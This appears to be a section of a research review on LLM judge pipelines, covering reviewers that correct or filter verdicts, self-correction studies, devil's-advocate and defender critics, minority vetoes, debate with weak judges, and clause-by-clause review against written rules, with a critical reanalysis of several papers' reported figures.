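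In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues let models revise their answers in response to a judge's complaints, and a program checked whether the revised answers followed the instructions. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that saw the answers and not the instructions. Models told to revise without feedback reached 87%, and models given an exact list of the failed requirements reached 90%. Few pipelines would hide the entire task from a judge, but hiding only the specific requirements did nearly as much damage.

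Some of this harm may be avoidable if the reviewer is free to abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed "not enough information" as a verdict and, in one condition, replaced all the evidence for each claim with passages about other claims. The two judges and two versions of the Tribunal tested in this condition decided only 7% to 14% of the claims, compared with 49% to 68% when they had the original evidence.

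## Experiments with prompted reviewers that correct or filter verdicts

The overturning rule implies that a reviewer that can replace verdicts will struggle to improve on a good judge. Filtering is easier, because the remaining verdicts become more accurate whenever the reviewer discards wrong ones at a higher rate than right ones. Two papers have tested these arrangements using prompted general-purpose models with no special training as reviewers. Reviewers that corrected verdicts mostly made them worse, while those that filtered verdicts left a smaller, more accurate set. These findings are compatible, since the filtering paper's results suggest that most of its reviewers would have lowered accuracy if they had reversed verdicts instead of discarding them.

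### Models that correct their own verdicts

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges and then had six of them review their own verdicts. The tests used eight datasets with 534 items in all. In six of the datasets, the judge decides whether an output contains something undesirable, such as instructions for a crime, personal information or text that could damage a brand. In another, it decides whether two short statements mean the same thing, and in the last, whether an answer is correct according to a reference. For each item, the judge chooses between two labels, such as "harmful" and "not_harmful", and explains its choice in at most 50 words.

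Each of the six judge models used three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed rules, and one that added worked examples to the rules. This made 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The reviewer was a fresh call to the same model. Its prompt contained the judge's entire task, including the question and the answer, followed by everything the judge had written. This was therefore full-record review. If the reviewer found no errors and agreed with the verdict, it only had to reply that the judgment was correct. Otherwise it wrote a new explanation and verdict.

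F1 fell in nearly all combinations. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 on average, and the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B, lost the most. Gemini 1.5 Flash with the detailed rules was one of the few combinations that improved, but only minimally. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that second-level judges are largely ineffective.

The individual losses for the larger models are too small to be strong evidence. The labels are roughly balanced, so a change of 0.01 in F1 corresponds to about five of the 534 verdicts. Some verdicts change even without review. When the researchers ran each judge five times on identical inputs, with the randomness setting at zero, agreement between runs was as low as 95.5% for one combination. Almost every combination moved in the same direction, which is more persuasive, but the 18 combinations are not independent tests because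 they share the same items and only six models.

Formatting errors may be part of the problem for Qwen2.5 7B. Review made it produce many more badly formatted outputs on the datasets whose items contain extra text, such as a second question and answer or a set of reference answers. A small model that can't keep to a long prompt would review badly even if it could recognise a wrong verdict.

There was also little room for improvement. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.96 with its best prompt, which on balanced labels means about 21 wrong verdicts in 534. At 96% accuracy, a reviewer's catch rate must be more than 24 times its false-alarm rate before overturning verdicts improves accuracy. A small loss here is weak evidence of how the same reviewer would do with a judge that makes more mistakes. The smaller models made more mistakes and still lost more, but they were fairly good judges too. To qualify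 for the later tests, models of their size needed an average F1 of at least 0.85 on a subset of the items, and at 85% accuracy the required ratio is still nearly six.

A further difficulty is that one person wrote all the labels. Biskupski and Kleber inspected the explanations given by GPT-4o and by QwQ, a reasoning model, and rated up to 98% of them as high quality. They attributed the few poor ones to the model interpreting the task differently from the annotator. If the best judges' errors are typically of this kind, a reviewer could correct them only by guessing how this annotator had understood the task.

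The experiment also leaves out the reviewers that seem most likely to succeed. Each model reviewed itself, and the paper classes none of the six as open reasoning models or as part of OpenAI's o-series. The o-series dropped out earlier because content filters blocked the harmful items. QwQ, which did well as a judge, did not take part because the review test was limited to fast models and GPT-4o. All six models date from 2024. But an earlier round gives one more hint that extra checking didn't help these models. One prompt told the judge to write its own response first, compare the two, and look for errors in its own evaluation before giving a verdict. It performed worse and less consistently than the prompts that only gave detailed rules.

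### Why a second look can do harm

Biskupski and Kleber explain their result with earlier work on self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise their answer, and then answer again, without outside help such as a calculator or a search engine. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows the percentage accuracy with and without the answer key on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

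| | First answer | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key sets the false-alarm rate in the overturning rule to zero, so any catch rate above zero improves accuracy. Even random guessing would help. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, so after a wrong first choice, two different random picks from the other four would fix half of the errors, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

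Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The more basic one is that the models couldn't reliably tell whether their own reasoning was correct, so they changed right answers as well as wrong ones. They also suggest that a model's first answer is already its best response to the question, and that adding an instruction to look for problems pulls it away from that answer. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. A more neutral request to verify the answer lowered accuracy less. GPT-4 Turbo then lost only half a percentage point on mathematics over two rounds, or one question in a sample of 200. But none of the wordings they tried raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

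This explanation fits the review of judges less neatly than Biskupski and Kleber suggest. They write that their results confirm that more capable models deteriorate less, but the results in the table above are mixed. GPT-4 deteriorated far less than GPT-3.5 on everyday knowledge but five times as much on mathematics. Huang and colleagues also restrict their claim to reasoning and say explicitly that models can properly evaluate whether a response is inappropriate, which is the task in most of the review experiment's datasets. That experiment therefore found losses in an area where self-correction had looked promising, which is more a new result than a confirmation.

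The reviewers in it should also have had an advantage over a model that reconsiders its own answer in the middle of a conversation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from somewhere else than when the identical text appeared in their own earlier thoughts. A reviewer that reads a judge's output as quoted material has this advantage, but most of the reviewers here still did harm.

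The evidence on self-correction has become more favorable since 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often noticed and repaired them as they continued writing. A benchmark paper, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), reports that reasoning-oriented models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve consistently with repeated refinement, though with diminishing returns in longer chains. A planted error may be easier for a model to spot than one it makes itself, because the model was not inclined to make it. Still, the two results together make it unwise to assume that a reasoning model would repeat GPT-3.5's losses.

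Results on answers do not transfer directly to verdicts either. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, locating the mistake, and fixing it. When a verdict has only two possible labels, detecting an error also reveals the correct label, which should make reviewing a verdict easier than correcting a long calculation. But the errors that remain may be harder to detect. According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the same work found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors are deeper.

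### Discarding verdicts that score badly

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) let reviewers discard verdicts but not change them. The reviewer panel's gain in precision is one of the main results in the survey by Silva and colleagues. The verdicts came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively right and the other is wrong, but the two are hard to tell apart. The questions cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer 61.71% of the time, while random guessing would average 50%.

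A reviewer then read the question, both answers, and the judge's reasons and decision, and scored the judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. GPT-4 had drafted the detailed descriptions from a basic human version, and it also set the weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of judgment | 0.20 |
| Logical soundness | 0.20 |
| Completeness of evaluation | 0.15 |
| Relevance to context | 0.15 |
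| Fairness | 0.10 |
| Clarity of explanation | 0.10 |
| Impactfulness | 0.10 |

The filter kept a judgment only if its weighted average was above 4.5. Accuracy counted for just a fifth of the score, so the filter could reject an accurate judgment and keep a less accurate one that did better on other criteria. For example, a judgment with 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else averages 4.6 and is kept, while one with 5 for accuracy and logic but 4 for the other five criteria averages 4.4 and is rejected.

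In practice, the seven criteria didn't help GPT-4o-mini to review itself. The share of kept verdicts that were right, in percent, was as follows:

| Filter | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 61.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini on itself, one overall score | 68.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini on itself, seven criteria | 68.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini on itself, seven longer criteria | 67.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven longer criteria | 70.15 |
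| GPT-4o-mini and Claude, vote | 77.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude, average score | 75.56 |
| Two reviewers, discussion | 72.58 |
| Two reviewers, discussion and summary | 65.38 |

The self-review with one overall score used a one-sentence rubric, which Li and colleagues took from the earlier Meta-Rewarding work. They suspect that criteria such as fairness, which hardly apply to coding questions, are distracting there.

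The paper's "majority vote" rule produced the best result. It accepts a verdict only if more than half of the reviewers score it above 4.5. With only two reviewers, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, both had to score it above 4.5. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it was reviewing its own verdicts.

Discussion worked less well than independent scoring. The second reviewer saw the first one's assessment before giving its own, and Li and colleagues think this made their opinions converge, so that part of the benefit of having two reviewers was lost. Assigning roles such as "expert" and "critic" lowered precision slightly, as did adding a third participant. When another model summarised the discussion, precision fell to 65.38%, below that of GPT-4o-mini reviewing itself alone. Silva and colleagues therefore overstate this paper's results when they write in their summary table that multi-agent judging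 consistently outperforms single evaluators.

The effect also varied by subject. The one-sentence self-review raised precision on knowledge questions from 62% to 74%, but lowered it from 79% to 71% on mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini discarded a larger share of its right verdicts than of its wrong ones.

### What the filters throw away

These percentages measure precision on the verdicts each filter kept, not accuracy on all 350 pairs. A filter that kept only three verdicts would have a precision of 100% if all three were correct. Assessing a filter therefore also requires its coverage, the share of verdicts it kept, which Li and colleagues don't report.

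For most of the single reviewers, the counts can be reconstructed because the paper gives precision for each subject to two decimal places, and only certain whole numbers fit. For example, a precision of 71.62% on knowledge questions must mean 53 right verdicts out of 74. The table below gives the reconstructed counts. Its last column shows what accuracy would have been if the reviewer had reversed the verdicts it discarded, assuming that each verdict chose one of the two answers. The yes/no reviewers had to say whether the judgment was correct, taking all the criteria together.

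| Reviewer of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | Kept | Right among kept | Right among discarded | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 216 (61.7%) | | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes/no | 314 | 199 (63.4%) | 17 of 36 | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no | 320 | 198 (61.9%) | 18 of 30 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, seven criteria | 185 | 127 (68.6%) | 89 of 165 | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, seven criteria | 236 | 155 (65.7%) | 61 of 114 | 59.4% |
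| Claude, seven longer criteria | 201 | 141 (70.1%) | 75 of 149 | 61.4% |

Whether a reviewer helps can depend on whether it filters verdicts or corrects them. With the seven criteria, GPT-4o-mini discarded 57% of its wrong verdicts and 41% of its right ones, which raised precision by seven points. If it had reversed those verdicts instead of discarding them, it would have fixed 76 and spoiled 89, lowering accuracy by almost four points. Corrections by Claude, the best single reviewer, would have left accuracy almost unchanged.

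The yes/no rows are closest to what Biskupski and Kleber tested, since their reviewer also had to approve or reject each judgment. GPT-4o approved 320 of the 350 judgments, and 18 of the 30 it rejected were correct. That is hardly better than rejecting 30 at random. GPT-4o was much more selective when it scored the judgments and only those above a high threshold were kept, but most of the discarded judgments were still correct.

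Whether the loss of coverage matters depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues want to use the surviving verdicts to train better judges, and discarding half of them may be fine if more are easy to produce. The loss matters more to someone who wants to know which of two chatbots is better. GPT-4o-mini's seven-criterion filter leaves 165 pairs without a verdict. If a coin toss decided those, overall accuracy would be about 60%, slightly lower than with no filter. The filter also removes verdicts unevenly across subjects. It kept 68% of those on mathematics, the judge's best subject, but only 48% of those on knowledge.

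The two-model vote must have had even lower coverage, because it could keep only verdicts that GPT-4o-mini approved. Its 79.07% on knowledge questions fits 34 right verdicts out of 43, or 68 out of 86. GPT-4o-mini approved only 74 under the seven criteria, so if the vote used those scores, it kept 43 of 154. On coding, 85.71% means six right out of seven, or a multiple of that, so the paper's most impressive number might be based on seven verdicts and can't be based on more than 21.

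The paper is also slightly inconsistent in how it averages precision. For the vote, the average score, the discussion without a summary and the one-sentence self-review, the overall figure is the average of the four subject precisions, weighted by the number of questions in each subject before filtering. For single reviewers with seven criteria, it is simply the share of kept verdicts that were right. Weighting by the original numbers is defensible because it stops a filter from gaining by keeping mostly easy subjects. But it means that the gap between 68.89% and 68.65% is meaningless, and that the paper has not shown that 77.26% of the verdicts the vote kept were right.

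A fair comparison would hold coverage constant. The vote is stricter than either reviewer alone, so some of its advantage may come from strictness, and a single reviewer with a higher threshold might do nearly as well. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) holds coverage equal when it compares Vouch, a method that tests programs written by language models, with model judges that decide which of the programs' answers to trust. Three judges built on Claude Haiku accepted 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.4% wrong answers, and Vouch accepted 0.2%, 0.1% and none on the same material. If coverage had differed, a judge could have looked better just by trusting fewer answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which studies judges that may decline to give a verdict, also reports coverage and the share of errors among accepted answers, along with each judge's raw accuracy.

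### Did the stronger reviewer simply judge again?

Li and colleagues also tried a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 50.29% of the pairs. When it reviewed itself, precision rose only to 51.76%, because it approved 340 of its 350 verdicts, according to the subject figures. The ten it rejected were all wrong, perhaps so garbled that even a weak reviewer noticed, but it approved the other 164 wrong verdicts. When GPT-4o reviewed the same judge with the seven criteria, precision reached 67.77%.

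The obvious reading is that a strong reviewer can rescue a weak judge. But a judge that is right half the time on pairs of answers is no better than a coin, and this suggests a less interesting explanation. Suppose GPT-4o ignores the judge's reasoning, decides for itself which answer is better, and approves the verdict if it matches. Let *q* be the share of pairs on which GPT-4o picks the right answer. The judge's coin lands on the right answer half the time, so a share *q*/2 of all verdicts are right and approved, and (1 − *q*)/2 are wrong and approved. The precision of the approved verdicts is then

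(*q*/2) / (*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2) = *q*

which is just GPT-4o's own accuracy. If this is what happened, the review achieved nothing except to throw away half of the pairs. It would have been better to drop Llama and use GPT-4o's verdicts on all 350.

The real process was probably less extreme, since GPT-4o scored seven criteria and had to exceed a threshold. The paper doesn't include the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to have GPT-4o judge the pairs directly. The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and Claude needs the same control. If two judges are each right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 53% of pairs and are right on 73% of those. Keeping only the verdicts on which they agree would therefore raise precision from 62% to 73% without any review. Real models' errors overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller, but it surely explains some of the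 improvement from 62% to 77%.

A control that takes less compute would be the judge's own confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares asking a model to verify its answer with using the probability it assigned to the answer's words, to see how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. It scores each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a set of science questions, verification by Qwen 7B scored about 0.89, while the probabilities scored only 0.555. That's encouraging for self-review as a filter, but the benefit didn't carry over to every model. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 7B's verification scored only about 0.67, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size was not a strong verifier of its own answers.

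Another weakness is that Li and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini and Claude for the vote because they had done best as single reviewers on the same 350 pairs later used to score the vote. This favors the vote somewhat, since part of the two models' lead may have been luck. Choosing the reviewers, rubric and threshold on one set of verdicts and reporting the result on another would remove this bias.

### Newer models and reviewers from other families

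No published study appears to repeat either experiment with current reasoning models as both judge and reviewer. The closest evidence on reviewers from another model family comes from studies of models checking answers to problems. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models too readily accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker of another family, possibly because they already check themselves while solving. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about medical images. Six models made 122,364 judgments of their own and each other's answers without being told which model had written them. The models were lenient in general, but they accepted their own wrong answers even more readily than those of other models.

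Review experiments that used the same model as judge and reviewer probably underestimate what a well-chosen different model could do, but a different model is not automatically a better reviewer. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) had a second model decide mathematics problems on which several answers from one model were closely split. This raised accuracy on those close cases by 24.2 points, but when the two models swapped roles, accuracy fell by 11.2 points. In a coding test, accuracy on the close cases fell by 24.5 points, even though the deciding model had about the same overall accuracy as the panel it overruled. These results come from 59, 51 and 14 close cases, so the sizes of the effects are rough, but they suggest that a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that need reviewing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*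 (2026) recommends measuring directly how much the two models' errors overlap, and argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the first model did not use.

Reasoning models have started to serve as second-level judges. In *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges that check whether an answer follows its instructions, four judges evaluate each requirement and re-evaluate those they disagree on. If they still disagree, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their rationales and make their own decisions. This limits review to the verdicts most likely to be wrong, where the rule for overturning a verdict is easiest to satisfy. On disputed cases with trusted labels, a majority of the judges was right only 69.5% of the time. But o3 working alone as an ordinary judge was right 79.9% of the time, so arbitration would have to beat that figure to show that reading the rationales helps.

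One recent medical study avoids the problem by not showing the second model the first model's verdict. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier checked claims about heart disease against passages from clinical guidelines. GPT-5.4 then judged 300 of the accepted claims again, with the same prompt and passages, and disputed 11. To estimate how many wrong claims the verifier had accepted, a clinician assessed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The estimate weights the error rate among the disputed claims by 11/300 and the rate in the random sample by 289/300. The random sample can reveal errors that both models missed. Checking only the disputed claims would have measured the second model's false alarms but not these shared errors.

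## Reviewers told to dissent or to apply written principles

The reviewers that corrected or filtered verdicts had the neutral task of scoring a judgment or saying whether it was right. A more specific instruction might make them more useful. A dissenting reviewer has to argue against the verdict rather than simply approve it, and a constitutional reviewer has to test the verdict against written principles. The evidence on both is somewhat indirect, because the main experiments with assigned dissent measure how well scores track human ratings of writing, and the most detailed study of written principles tests first-level judges.

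### A critic that has to object

Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024), in *DEBATE*, borrowed the devil's advocate from research on human groups, where giving one member the role of critic can counter groupthink. Their system has a Scorer, which is the judge, a Critic, which is the reviewer, and a Commander, which passes messages between them and keeps a record of the discussion. It works as follows:

1. The Commander gives the Scorer a text and a quality to rate, such as coherence.
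2. The Scorer returns a score.
3. The Commander forwards the task and the score to the Critic. The Critic's prompt tells it to play devil's advocate and to criticise the score as much as possible.
4. If the Critic replies "NO ISSUE", the process ends. Otherwise the Scorer reads the criticism and scores the text again.
5. The exchange repeats up to a fixed number of rounds, and the Scorer's last score stands.

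This is full-record review by a reviewer that can only comment, since the Scorer decides whether to change anything.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news article summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with those ratings, which is 1 if the system ranks the summaries in the same order as people did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

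| Model | Single judge | Neutral critic | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.472 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.290 | not reported | 0.421 |

The system with a neutral critic differs from DEBATE only in the critic's instructions. It did slightly worse than a single judge, so DEBATE's gain seems to come from telling the critic to object and not from having a second model. On a set of chatbot replies, a neutral critic did help GPT-4, but the devil's advocate helped about three times as much. Milder versions of the critic's prompt also did worse than the strictest one. More rounds helped up to the fourth, but the fifth lowered the correlation slightly.

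Other results also suggest that discussion without assigned positions achieves little. In *ChatEval* (2023), several ChatGPT judges with identical role prompts were 53.8% accurate, the same as a single judge, while judges with different roles reached 60%. In *CLIN* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Claude scored the creativity of short Persian literary texts and then commented on each other's assessments. Their final scores matched human ratings no better than their initial scores did, and about as well as a majority vote.

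### Adding a defender

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) added a defender to answer the critic. A Grader scores the text, a Critic argues against the score, and a Defender tries to refute the Critic's argument. The Grader weighs both sides and revises its score if it finds the criticism convincing. The cycle repeats until the Critic or the Defender ends it.

In one of the paper's examples, the Grader gave a text 3 points for coherence. The Critic argued for 1, the Defender called that too harsh and argued for 2, and the Grader settled on 2, which matched the human rating. In another example, the Grader again gave a 3 where the human rating was 2. The Critic argued for 2, the Defender argued for keeping the 3, and the Grader sided with the Critic. The Defender was right only in the first example, and both outcomes depended on the Grader recognising the better argument.

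A single GPT-4o judge scored 0.517 on SummEval, compared with 0.592 for DEBATE and 0.621 for CourtEval using the same model. Four rounds of CourtEval take about twelve times as long as a single judge.

CourtEval's gain over DEBATE needs an independent replication, because the published figures are oddly regular. With GPT-4o as the model, CourtEval's correlations are 4.8% to 5.0% higher than DEBATE's for each of the four qualities and on both correlation measures. The DEBATE figures, which Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar say they reproduced, are 0.7% to 0.9% lower than those Kim and colleagues published for GPT-4, again for every quality and on both measures. The differences between separate runs with different models would normally vary more than that.

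### The cost of objecting to everything

The main drawback of an assigned dissenter is that it can talk the judge out of a right verdict, and a correlation can miss this. Suppose three summaries deserve scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the critic persuades the judge to lower each score by one point. The order hasn't changed, so the correlation with the right scores is still perfect. But if the pass mark is 4, the second summary now fails when it should have passed. The correlations for DEBATE and CourtEval therefore don't show how often the critic spoils a right verdict.

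Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar list three recurring errors in CourtEval's fluency scores. CourtEval penalises small grammatical slips too heavily, gives formal language higher scores even where the context doesn't call for it, and marks down abrupt transitions in texts that are coherent overall. These errors remained even though the Defender is meant to catch excessive criticism.

In terms of the overturning rule, a reviewer that objects to every verdict has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If the judge is right 84% of the time, 84 of every 100 objections are to correct verdicts, and an objection alone doesn't indicate whether the verdict is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help, and something other than the reviewer has to assess it. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes an essay-grading system that takes this into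 account. Its Advocate may describe only an essay's strengths and its Skeptic only the weaknesses, and neither may assign a score.

Another option is to let the critic agree. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model answer programming and logic problems whose solutions a program could check. A critic then examined each answer, chose whether to agree or disagree, and gave its reasons to a weaker judge. The judge could see the problem and the answer throughout. In the comparison condition, the only argument the judge received was the first model's defense of its own answer.

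Adding the critic raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models. In the other two it changed almost nothing. The critic helped mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers, and nearly all of the improvement came from its first message. Continuing the debate left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objection. In a successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes *n* and a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the sum can't be smaller than 2*n* − 1, and gave *n* = 3 with a sum of 3 as an input on which the program would fail. The judge worked through the input, found that the smallest possible sum was 5, and reversed its verdict.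 In a failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for zero that the program didn't contain. That judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it was given only the defence, but in 31% when a critic took part.

The experiment had no critic that was obliged to object, so it can't show that the freedom to agree was responsible for the result. Elasky and colleagues also found that the first version of the judge's prompt, which encouraged scepticism, made the judge reject many more right answers without a matching drop in the wrong answers it accepted. The prompts that told Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its own answers had a similar drawback.

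### Letting a few objections overrule the majority

A developer can also give objections more weight without telling any model to object. The 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback generally approved nearly all of the valid feedback, but also most of the invalid feedback. A majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the voters share, and one with a threshold of eight votes caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

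For 1,000 items with the dataset's 7.5% share of invalid feedback, those rates give the following result:

| | Veto passes | Veto rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback is valid | 883 | 42 | 925 |
| Feedback is invalid | 52 | 23 | 75 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Almost two thirds of the veto's rejections are wrong, and its overall accuracy of 90.7% is lower than the 92.5% that passing everything would achieve. Its pass rate of 93.5% is still only one point away from the true share of valid feedback, because the 42 wrong rejections nearly cancel out the 52 wrong passes. This explains how the paper can report a largest error of 2.8% for the veto, since that figure measures error in the estimated quality of a whole system, not the reliability of single verdicts. The largest error was 17.6% for an individual judge and 4.8% for the majority vote.

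The veto is also less sensitive to missing votes. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, often because of formatting errors. Under the majority vote, an item could fall short of eight approvals because votes were missing, and the largest error was 14.8% until the researchers repaired most of the gaps. The gaps hardly affected the veto because it counts only explicit objections.

The judges' objections were far from independent. If each of the 14 judges wrongly rejected 4% of valid items at random, four or more would reject the same item about 0.2% of the time, but the veto rejected 4.5% of valid items. Several models evidently rejected the same valid feedback. The threshold of four isn't universal, since Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find it. With judges that object more often, a threshold of four might reject far too much valid feedback.

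### Dissent when the decider hasn't read the text

The critics in DEBATE and CourtEval, and the judge who hears them, all have the text. Assigned opposition has a different potential benefit if the decider doesn't have it. Let V₁ be the judge's report and V₂ a report by a dissenter that has read the raw evidence. Then

I(T; V₁, V₂) ≥ I(T; V₁)

so two reports can contain more information about the truth than one. They contain no more if the dissenter has read only V₁, because it then has nothing to add about the case except its general knowledge.

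In the altered bookstore example, the judge's report gives the price of the history books as $35. A decider that sees only this report has no evidence against that price. If a dissenter with access to the question objects that the books cost $30, the decider has two conflicting prices, and a program could settle the dispute by searching the question for the correct one. Omissions also become easier to find. For example, a dissenter with the transcript of a medical consultation can name the allergy that the judge overlooked.

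Requiring a reviewer to dissent helps only if its objections depend on the facts. A dissenter that has to object might claim that the books cost $30 even when they cost $35. A decider that can't look up the price would get the same two reports whether the objection was right or wrong, so the objection wouldn't help it decide.

Debate researchers have studied such deciders as a model of human supervisors who know less than the AI systems they oversee. In an influential 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the models could read and the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues describe the results of the earlier literature as mixed. Debate looked most useful when the debaters could bring up evidence that the judge lacked, and when the alternative was a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.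 That adviser is a weak baseline, because an ordinary judge's report should be right more often. When judges could see all the evidence, the earlier studies found small gains or none. The three large gains that Elasky and colleagues report with recent models show that debate can help without hidden evidence, but they measured those gains against a one-sided defence rather than an independent report.

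### Model dissent and human disagreement

*ProofAgent Harness* (2026), an evaluation tool for AI agents, has a rigorous, a lenient and a contrarian juror by default. It treats a score as more stable if the jurors converge, and also treats disagreement between them as a signal. But agreement between models with different roles doesn't guarantee that human experts would agree too, since the Thai bar-exam study shows that models can agree where human experts don't.

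In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, using the same question, grading regulation and model solution. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The regulation gives 0 to 1 marks for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify which range applies when the citation is missing. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 marks, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

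Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 marks on the three answers, and another three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, was close to the strict examiner. Its marks of 1, 0.5 and 5.5 fit the strict reading on two answers but not on the third, and across all 15 answers its scores barely correlated with the strict examiner's. According to the study, no model reproduced the minority reading. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to do so than small ones.

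The study examined Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro more closely. Every justification the three models gave for these answers mentioned the missing section, so they had detected the problem but rated it as less serious than the strict examiner did.

The usual way of choosing judges makes this worse. Developers check how closely a judge agrees with human ratings, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes for systems that rate generated text. If two of three examiners take the lenient view, a model that takes the strict view agrees less with the panel and is less likely to be chosen.

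None of the 26 models was told to dissent, so the study doesn't show whether a dissenter would have argued the strict case. It might have done so on these three answers, but it would match the strict examiner poorly overall, because it would look for faults everywhere. The strict examiner was only somewhat harsher than the two colleagues on the other 12 answers, averaging 5.5 marks compared with their 6.1 and 6.3, and gave two of those answers more marks than either colleague did. The much larger difference on the three contested answers came from a specific view about one gap in the regulation. A developer could tell a model to argue that a missing citation makes the reasoning unusable, but only after learning that lawyers disagree about this.

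The sample is very small, with one dissenting examiner and three answers to a single question. Disagreement among models was also informative in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), where four judges labelled 300 conversations by the stance a chatbot had taken. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the stance was hard to tell from neutrality. Dissent among models can therefore help a developer find cases that need human review. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case doesn't need it, because the three models in the Thai study were within 1.5 marks of each other on answers where the examiners were 4.5 to 7 marks apart.

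### Testing a verdict clause by clause

A constitutional reviewer breaks the rule into clauses and checks whether the judge's findings satisfy each one, without needing to take a side. Under a hypothetical content-filter rule, a message counts as harassment if (a) it targets a real, identifiable person and (b) it threatens or demeans that person, unless (c) it only criticises a public figure's professional performance. A judge labels a message as harassment because it threatens someone called Marta.

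The reviewer first looks for a finding on clause (a). The rationale names a target but doesn't establish that she is real. The reported threat satisfies clause (b), and clause (c) doesn't apply to threats. The reviewer reports that the verdict lacks support on clause (a). A verdict-only reviewer has to stop there. A full-record reviewer can open the conversation, find that Marta is a character in the user's novel, and overturn the verdict.

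Unlike a devil's advocate, a reviewer applying written principles doesn't have to object when every clause is satisfied, and when it does object, it names the clause that someone else should check. But no published experiment seems to have measured how often such a reviewer catches errors or raises false alarms. More criteria don't guarantee better review, as GPT-4o-mini's seven-criterion filter showed.

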